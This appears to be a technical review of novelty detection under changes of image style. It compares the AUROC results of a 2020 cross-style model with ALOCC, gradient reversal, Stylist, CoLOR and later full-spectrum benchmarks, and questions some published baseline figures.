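| Method | SVHN to MNIST | MNIST to USPS | USPS to MNIST | SVHN to USPS | Mean as published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.642 | 0.602 | 0.651 | 0.587 | 0.620 |
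| ALOCC | 0.702 | 0.633 | 0.702 | 0.633 | 0.667 |
| Gradient reversal | 0.718 | 0.863 | 0.859 | 0.667 | 0.776 |
| ALOCC with gradient reversal | 0.851 | 0.903 | 0.895 | 0.845 | 0.873 |
| Proposed model | 0.919 | 0.945 | 0.928 | 0.895 | 0.921 |

The proposed model beats the best baseline in all four tests, by 0.033 to 0.068. The two models are fairly similar, since both use labelled source images and unlabelled target images, and both combine a softmax score with a score from a redrawn image. The source of the gain is still unclear, because the proposed model replaces the domain classifier with cross-style redrawing and also has a second generator and a second discriminator. The experiments do not include versions with some of these parts removed, whereas Oza and Patel's tests of the patch-based method did.

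The size of the lead is also uncertain, because the table gives only one figure per test and ALOCC's results can vary a lot. ALOCC scored 0.81 on MNIST in the opening experiment but 0.702 in this table, with the same known and novel digits. That difference is more than twice the proposed model's average lead. Unstable training may be the reason. Sabokrou and colleagues warn that stopping training too early or too late harms the results, and Zaheer and colleagues found that an ALOCC-style detector's performance on surveillance video changed substantially even between consecutive passes through the training data. Still, the proposed model leads in all four tests, which is better evidence than a lead in one.

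### Does the opening experiment show harm from the shift?

The table also casts doubt on the paper's motivating experiment. Oza and colleagues attribute the MNIST-trained detector's fall from 0.81 to 0.63 on USPS to the change of dataset, but ALOCC scores 0.633 on USPS even when trained on USPS. If the shift had caused the fall, training on USPS should have recovered much of the loss, so USPS may simply be harder for ALOCC.

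This doesn't rule out harm from the shift. USPS has far fewer training images than MNIST, which may have weakened the detector trained on it, and ALOCC is so unstable that any comparison between two runs is unreliable. The MNIST-trained detector also gave lower scores to USPS digits, which remains a problem for any threshold set on MNIST.

The first and third rows of the table are better evidence that the shift also harms the ranking of images. Both methods train a classifier on the same source labels and use the same score. They differ only in whether training matches the target features to the source features. Matching raised AUROC from 0.602 to 0.863 with MNIST as the source and USPS as the target, and from 0.651 to 0.859 in the other direction. SVHN's photographs look much less like handwriting, and the gain was only about 0.08 on the two pairs that used it as the source. Adding ALOCC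 to gradient reversal raised AUROC on those pairs by a further 0.133 and 0.178.

### The Office-31 results

Office-31 contains 31 classes of object in three collections. The Amazon images are product pictures on white backgrounds, while the Webcam and DSLR images come from an office and differ in quality. Oza and colleagues treated the first 10 classes as known and classes 11 to 30 as novel, and extracted features with AlexNet. In this table, A, W and D stand for Amazon, Webcam and DSLR, and pairs are grouped by target.

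| Method | A to D | W to D | A to W | D to W | W to A | D to A | Mean as published | Mean recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.719 | 0.862 | 0.835 | 0.842 | 0.655 | 0.606 | 0.737 | 0.753 |
| ALOCC | 0.776 | 0.983 | 0.725 | 0.884 | 0.608 | 0.570 | 0.758 | 0.758 |
| Gradient reversal | 0.766 | 0.988 | 0.730 | 0.890 | 0.624 | 0.572 | 0.762 | 0.762 |
| ALOCC with gradient reversal | 0.783 | 0.987 | 0.759 | 0.898 | 0.640 | 0.576 | 0.774 | 0.774 |
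| Proposed model | 0.877 | 0.938 | 0.863 | 0.940 | 0.824 | 0.807 | 0.877 | 0.875 |

The proposed model's published mean score is about 0.10 higher than the best baseline's, twice its lead on digits. The individual figures are puzzling. ALOCC trains only on the target, so its score on DSLR should not depend on the source, and on digits its two scores for each target are identical. But it scores 0.776 on DSLR with Amazon as the source and 0.983 with Webcam. Plain softmax beats ALOCC with gradient reversal on three of the six pairs, although it came last in every digit test. The proposed model scores lower than three of the baselines from Webcam to DSLR.

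In the rows for those three baselines, all 18 individual figures and the three means are identical to results that Panareda Busto and Gall published in 2017 for other methods. The ALOCC row matches their figures for DAN, a network that reduces a measured difference between source and target features. The gradient reversal row matches their figures for RTN, an extension of DAN. The row for ALOCC with gradient reversal matches their figures for Ganin and Lempitsky's gradient reversal method on its own.

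The 2017 figures are classification accuracies, not AUROC values, averaged over ten known classes and one "unknown" class. They come from open-set domain adaptation, where the training data include images of unknown classes. Oza and colleagues label their table as AUROC and do not mention the match, and there is no published explanation for it.

If the three rows are those accuracies, the oddities are explained. DAN, RTN and gradient reversal all learn from the source, so their results change with it. They do best from Webcam to DSLR because those two collections show the same setting through different cameras. *Open Set Domain Adaptation for Image and Action Recognition* (Panareda Busto, Iqbal and Gall, 2019) describes that shift as close to zero. Accuracies also need not rank in any particular order against the AUROC of the softmax baseline or the proposed model.

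Unless the match has some other explanation, only the comparison with softmax is usable on Office-31. The proposed model scores higher than softmax on all six pairs, by 0.028 on Amazon to Webcam and by as much as 0.201 on DSLR to Amazon. The recalculated means differ by 0.122. But softmax never uses the target images, so a simpler method that did might have gained as much. The only evidence that redrawing images works better than gradient reversal comes from the four tests on digits.

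## What it takes to tell a new class from a new appearance

The 2020 model's lead in the four tests on digits depends on the target training images containing no novel classes and on AUROC measuring only how the target images ranked against each other. Anyone using the detector has to obtain target training images without novel classes and choose a threshold.

### Keeping novel classes out of the target data

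MNIST and USPS come with labels, so a researcher can leave out the digits 5 to 9, but a real user has only unlabelled images of the new style. Someone could remove the novel ones by hand, but a person who can tell that an image shows a known class can usually name the class with little extra effort. The user would then have a labelled target dataset, which the method was supposed to make unnecessary.

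The premise is more realistic when the user controls what is in front of the camera. A factory that makes five known parts and installs a new camera can photograph those parts and be fairly sure the pictures show nothing else. A company that films the streets of a new city for an autonomous vehicle can't be sure its footage shows only known objects, and it wants a detector because of the unfamiliar ones.

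If the target training data accidentally includes novel images, feature matching pulls them towards the known classes, as happened to the unknown digits in Saito and colleagues' test.

### A perfect ranking can hide false alarms

Suppose a designer sets the threshold at 0.5 using source images. Two known target images score 0.40 and 0.45, and two novel target images score 0.10 and 0.20. Both known images score higher than both novel ones, so the AUROC is 1. But all four scores are below 0.5, so the detector rejects both known images as novel.

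Every target training image belongs to a known class, so the designer can hold some of them back, score them after training and set a new threshold that 95% of them exceed. This requires no labels. In the example, a threshold of 0.35 would accept both known images and reject both novel ones. Oza and colleagues report only AUROC, so their results don't show how well a reset threshold would work.

The reset also fails if the target data include novel images. Suppose 100 of 1,000 held-back images are novel, and all 100 score lower than every known image. The threshold that 95% of the images exceed then falls in the middle of the novel scores, so the detector would accept about half of the novel images even though its ranking is perfect.

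### What other methods need instead

Two later methods don't need clean target data. *Robust Novelty Detection through Style-Conscious Feature Ranking* (Smeu, Burceanu and colleagues, 2023) introduced Stylist, which needs training images in several labelled styles. *Open-Set Domain Adaptation Under Background Distribution Shift* (Chaudhari, Wald and Saria, 2025) introduced CoLOR, which allows novel classes in the target data but limits how the known classes can change.

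| Method | Labels in the training data | Unlabelled target images | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 model | Classes, in one style | Known classes only | Each class keeps a similar shape in the new style |
| Stylist | Styles, at least two | None | Features that vary between the training styles are also unreliable in a new one |
| CoLOR | Classes, in the source | Known and novel classes | Known target images fall within the range of the source, and novel ones fall outside it |

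Stylist starts from the features of a network that someone else has already trained. For each feature $f_i$, it compares the distribution of values in every pair of training styles $a$ and $b$:

$$\text{score}_i = \mathbb{E}_{a \neq b}\Big[W\big(p(f_i \mid a),\; p(f_i \mid b)\big)\Big].$$

$W$ is the Wasserstein distance, the average distance by which the values in one distribution would have to move to produce the other. A feature with a high score changes a lot from style to style, so Stylist drops it. An ordinary novelty detector then uses the remaining features. Stylist doesn't use class labels, so in principle it could run on the 2020 training data, with the source and the clean target set as its two styles.

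The gains vary between datasets. The largest was on satellite photographs of buildings, where the AUROC of one nearest-neighbour detector rose from 0.419 to 0.499, which is no better than chance. On DomainNet, with quick drawings and sketches as the new styles, no detector using features from a small network (ResNet-18) scored above 0.528. Switching to features from BLIP-2, a large network trained on images and text, helped far more than dropping features did. With one nearest-neighbour detector, AUROC was 0.506 with all the ResNet-18 features, 0.651 with all the BLIP-2 features and 0.658 after Stylist had removed some of the BLIP-2 features. Smeu and colleagues tried keeping different shares of the features and report the best result, but a user without novel examples couldn't know which share to keep.

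CoLOR looks for target images that are unlike anything in the source. If $\alpha(h)$ is the share of target images that a detector $h$ flags as novel, and $\beta(h)$ is the share of source images that it flags, the aim is

$$\max_h \; \alpha(h) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \beta(h) \leq 0.01 .$$

No source image is novel, so any flag on one is a false alarm. CoLOR trains ten versions of the detector's last layer to flag different shares of the target images, from 2% to 45%. It keeps the version that flags the most target images while flagging no more than 1% of source images.

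A simpler approach is to train a classifier to tell source images from target images and treat resemblance to the target images as a sign of novelty. This goes wrong when the mix of known classes changes. If bakeries are rare in the source and common in the target, the classifier learns to associate bakeries with the target, so they look novel even though they are a known class. CoLOR is less prone to this error because flagging bakeries would also flag the few in the source and use up the 1% allowance.

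### When no algorithm can do better than chance

Chaudhari and colleagues prove that some restriction on the shift is necessary. Earlier work used a condition called strong positivity, under which each known class has some images that belong to it alone. Their Lemma 1 states that, even under this condition, any algorithm has an expected error of at least one half on some problems that a perfect detector could solve.

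The proof uses a world with only four possible images and compares two problems.

| Image | In the source | In the target | Problem 1 | Problem 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Usual image of class 1 | Absent | | |
| B | Usual image of class 2 | Absent | | |
| C | Rare image of class 2 | Half of the images | Known | Novel |
| D | Rare image of class 1 | Half of the images | Novel | Known |

Both problems have the same labelled source data and the same unlabelled target data, so an algorithm can't distinguish between them. If it is wrong about a share $\delta$ of the target images in Problem 1, it is wrong about $1-\delta$ of them in Problem 2, because the known and novel images are swapped. Its error is therefore one half or more in at least one of the problems, even if more data are collected.

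In both problems, the known target images fall within the range of the source, since C and D both occur there, so that condition alone isn't enough. It doesn't rule out a novel image that also occurs in the source. CoLOR's separability assumption therefore has to mean that novel images differ from the source images, not just from the known images in the target. To check this in their experiments, Chaudhari and colleagues used the true labels to train a classifier to separate the novel class from the known ones, and treated an AUROC above 0.98 as ideal.

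Moving from SVHN to MNIST violates the range assumption instead, because a handwritten 3 on a plain background is outside the range of SVHN's colour photographs. A detector that flagged every MNIST image and no SVHN image would satisfy CoLOR's rule perfectly, but it would reject the threes along with the eights. A person can see that a handwritten 3 has the same shape as a 3 on a house, but the rule doesn't require a detector to use that resemblance.

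The 2020 model can work here because its clean target data show what the known classes look like in the new style. With unlimited clean target data, and novel classes that look different from the known ones, a detector could work without the source and reject anything unlike the target data. Real target datasets are limited, and ALOCC, which trained on the target alone, did much worse than the 2020 model on the digits. The labelled source partly makes up for the limited target data, but it can't replace the guarantee that those data are clean.

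### CoLOR on indoor and outdoor scenes

The main test of CoLOR used SUN397, a collection of photographs of places. The known classes were indoor scenes, such as shops and workplaces, and the novel classes were natural outdoor scenes, such as mountains and forests. Chaudhari and colleagues created the shift by changing the proportions of subtypes within each known class, such as the share of bakeries among the shops. About 7% of the target images were novel.

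CoLOR's AUROC was 0.98. The next best method, ANNA, which was designed for open-set domain adaptation of images, reached 0.93. The source-or-target classifier scored 0.91, and Saito and colleagues' method scored 0.86. The source-or-target classifier scored 1.00 without the change in proportions, so the shift accounts for its drop to 0.91.

CoLOR's lead was much smaller on the other two datasets, at 0.77 against 0.76 on small photographs (CIFAR-100) and 0.79 against 0.76 on product reviews. Telling a forest from a shop, as in SUN397, is also fairly easy. Most importantly for a comparison with the 2020 model, the known scenes in the source and target are all photographs from the same collection. The SUN397 result shows that CoLOR can handle a changed mix of familiar images, but it is little evidence of how CoLOR would do on house numbers and handwriting.

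### Detectors often respond more to style than to class

The 2020 tests compare known and novel images in the same target style. Later tests compare images across styles, which can give a different result. In the threshold example, suppose two novel images in the old style score 0.47 and 0.48. Both score higher than the known target images (0.40 and 0.45), so the AUROC for this comparison is 0, although it was 1 within the target style.

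Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023) made such comparisons on a large scale in *ImageNet-OOD*. They assembled 31,807 images from 637 classes absent from ImageNet-1K, the standard 1,000-class dataset for training image classifiers. The images came from the wider ImageNet collection, so they look much like the training images. They also removed classes that people can't reliably tell apart from known ones, such as violas, which look like violins.

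They then tested nine detectors on 13 networks. The table gives the average AUROC for separating known classes from these new ones. The ViM detector combines class scores with a measure of how unusual the features are.

| Known test images | Softmax | ViM | Nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 0.798 | 0.798 | 0.593 |
| Corrupted photographs | 0.555 | 0.464 | 0.397 |
| Artistic renditions | 0.480 | 0.359 | 0.369 |
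| Sketches | 0.464 | 0.318 | 0.263 |

On artistic renditions and sketches, all nine detectors had an AUROC below 0.5, meaning that more often than not they gave a photograph of a new class a higher "known" score than a rendition or sketch of a known class. Plain softmax had the highest AUROC on both sets, and the best of the newer detectors beat it by less than 0.01 on ordinary photographs.

Some of this sensitivity does not depend on what the network has learned. Yang and colleagues ran detectors on networks with random weights, which have learned no classes, so AUROC should be about 0.5. It was for new classes, but the detectors still flagged blurred photographs as novel and accepted noisy ones as known.

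In these figures, a change of style often lowers the score more than a change of class does. A single threshold for photographs and sketches would then reject many known sketches or accept many novel photographs, even if the detector ranks known sketches above novel ones.

### Full-spectrum tests in 2025 and 2026

A full-spectrum test counts restyled images of known classes as known. Researchers still test many new detectors only the older way, with known test images from the same distribution as the training images. The main benchmark in *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Guglielmo and Masana, 2026) is one example.

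Liu and colleagues, who work on detecting new objects built from familiar parts, ran a particularly hard version of this test. Their known test images covered 314 ImageNet classes and came from four collections that differ from the original photographs, including sketches and artistic renditions. The novel images were ordinary ImageNet photographs of the other 686 classes, so a detector that reacted to style would rank the known images as more novel than the novel ones.

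Their component-based detector uses CLIP, a network trained to match images with text. A language model first lists the visible parts of each known class, such as a bird's head. The detector finds those parts in the image and scores how well each one matches its description. It then adds a weighted score based on comparing the arrangement of the parts with that in a small set of training images. The detector shares an aim with the patch-mismatch idea, but it uses named parts and their positions and needs no further training.

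The component-based detector's AUROC was 0.796, or 0.801 when it also used invented names for possible novel classes. The best competing method reached 0.690, compared with 0.663 for a softmax score based on CLIP, 0.647 for ViM and 0.613 for the largest raw class score. A faster version of the detector, which uses the list of parts but doesn't locate them in the image, scored 0.683, so most of the gain comes from finding the parts and checking their arrangement.

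This is a clear improvement, but at a threshold that accepts 95% of the known images, the detector still accepts 58% of the novel ones. It processes about 1.5 images per second, compared with 89 for the CLIP softmax score. CLIP may also have seen many of the "novel" classes, and many sketches, in its own training. Chaudhari and colleagues object to tests with such models because CLIP's training data aren't public, so nobody can be sure that a class is new to it.

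Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that a better score won't solve the problem for a classifier trained only on known classes, because training doesn't require the classifier to learn what sets a new class apart. They trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and tested it on dogs. Its features for dogs overlapped heavily with those for cats, and a detector based on distances between features reached an AUROC of only 0.537.

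One common remedy is outlier exposure, which trains the classifier to be uncertain about an extra set of images from outside the known classes. The patch-based method's optional reference data serve a similar purpose. Li and colleagues say outlier exposure doesn't fix the basic mismatch, since the classifier's uncertainty about a label still doesn't measure whether the class is new. It could also do harm under covariate shift, because if the extra images include drawings, the classifier may learn to be uncertain about drawings in general, including those of known classes.

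### Should a detector flag a known object in a new style?

All these figures depend on whether the detector should accept a sketch of a known class. Smeu and colleagues think it should. They give the example of a self-driving car crossing a continent. Unfamiliar styles of house shouldn't change how it drives, but a new type of intersection should make it hand control to the driver. Accepting restyled objects also makes sense when collecting examples of new classes, because flagging a sketch of a known class wastes a labeller's time. Li and colleagues add that researchers have turned to detecting natural changes in appearance when they could be building models that handle them.

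The opposing view, which Yang and colleagues describe as failure detection, is that a detector should flag any image the classifier gets wrong, whether the cause is a new class or a new style. If a car's vision system mistakes a snow-covered stop sign for something else, the mistake is dangerous even though stop signs are a known class.

The choice has a large effect on the results. When sketches are tested against new classes, softmax has an AUROC of 0.464 if the detector should accept every sketch, but 0.768 if it should accept only the sketches that the classifier labels correctly. The choice can also change which of two detectors does better. On ordinary photographs, the largest raw class score beats softmax by 0.007 at detecting new classes but loses to it by 0.028 at detecting failures. Yang and colleagues found that the raw score's small advantage came from giving higher scores to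 known images that the classifier had mislabelled, which improves new-class detection but is a fault in failure detection.

Accepting a restyled image helps classification only if the classifier can then label it correctly. In Saito and colleagues' test, the classifier labeled only about a third of the known digits correctly before adaptation, so there was a good case for flagging them. After gradient reversal, it labeled most of them correctly, so flagging them would have discarded mostly correct answers.

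The 2020 shift paper treats inputs from known classes as ones to accept, even when their appearance changes. Its detector only separates "known" from "novel", so accepting a handwritten 3 counts as a success even if the classifier labels it a 2. A system that also acts on the label needs a separate score for how likely that label is to be right.
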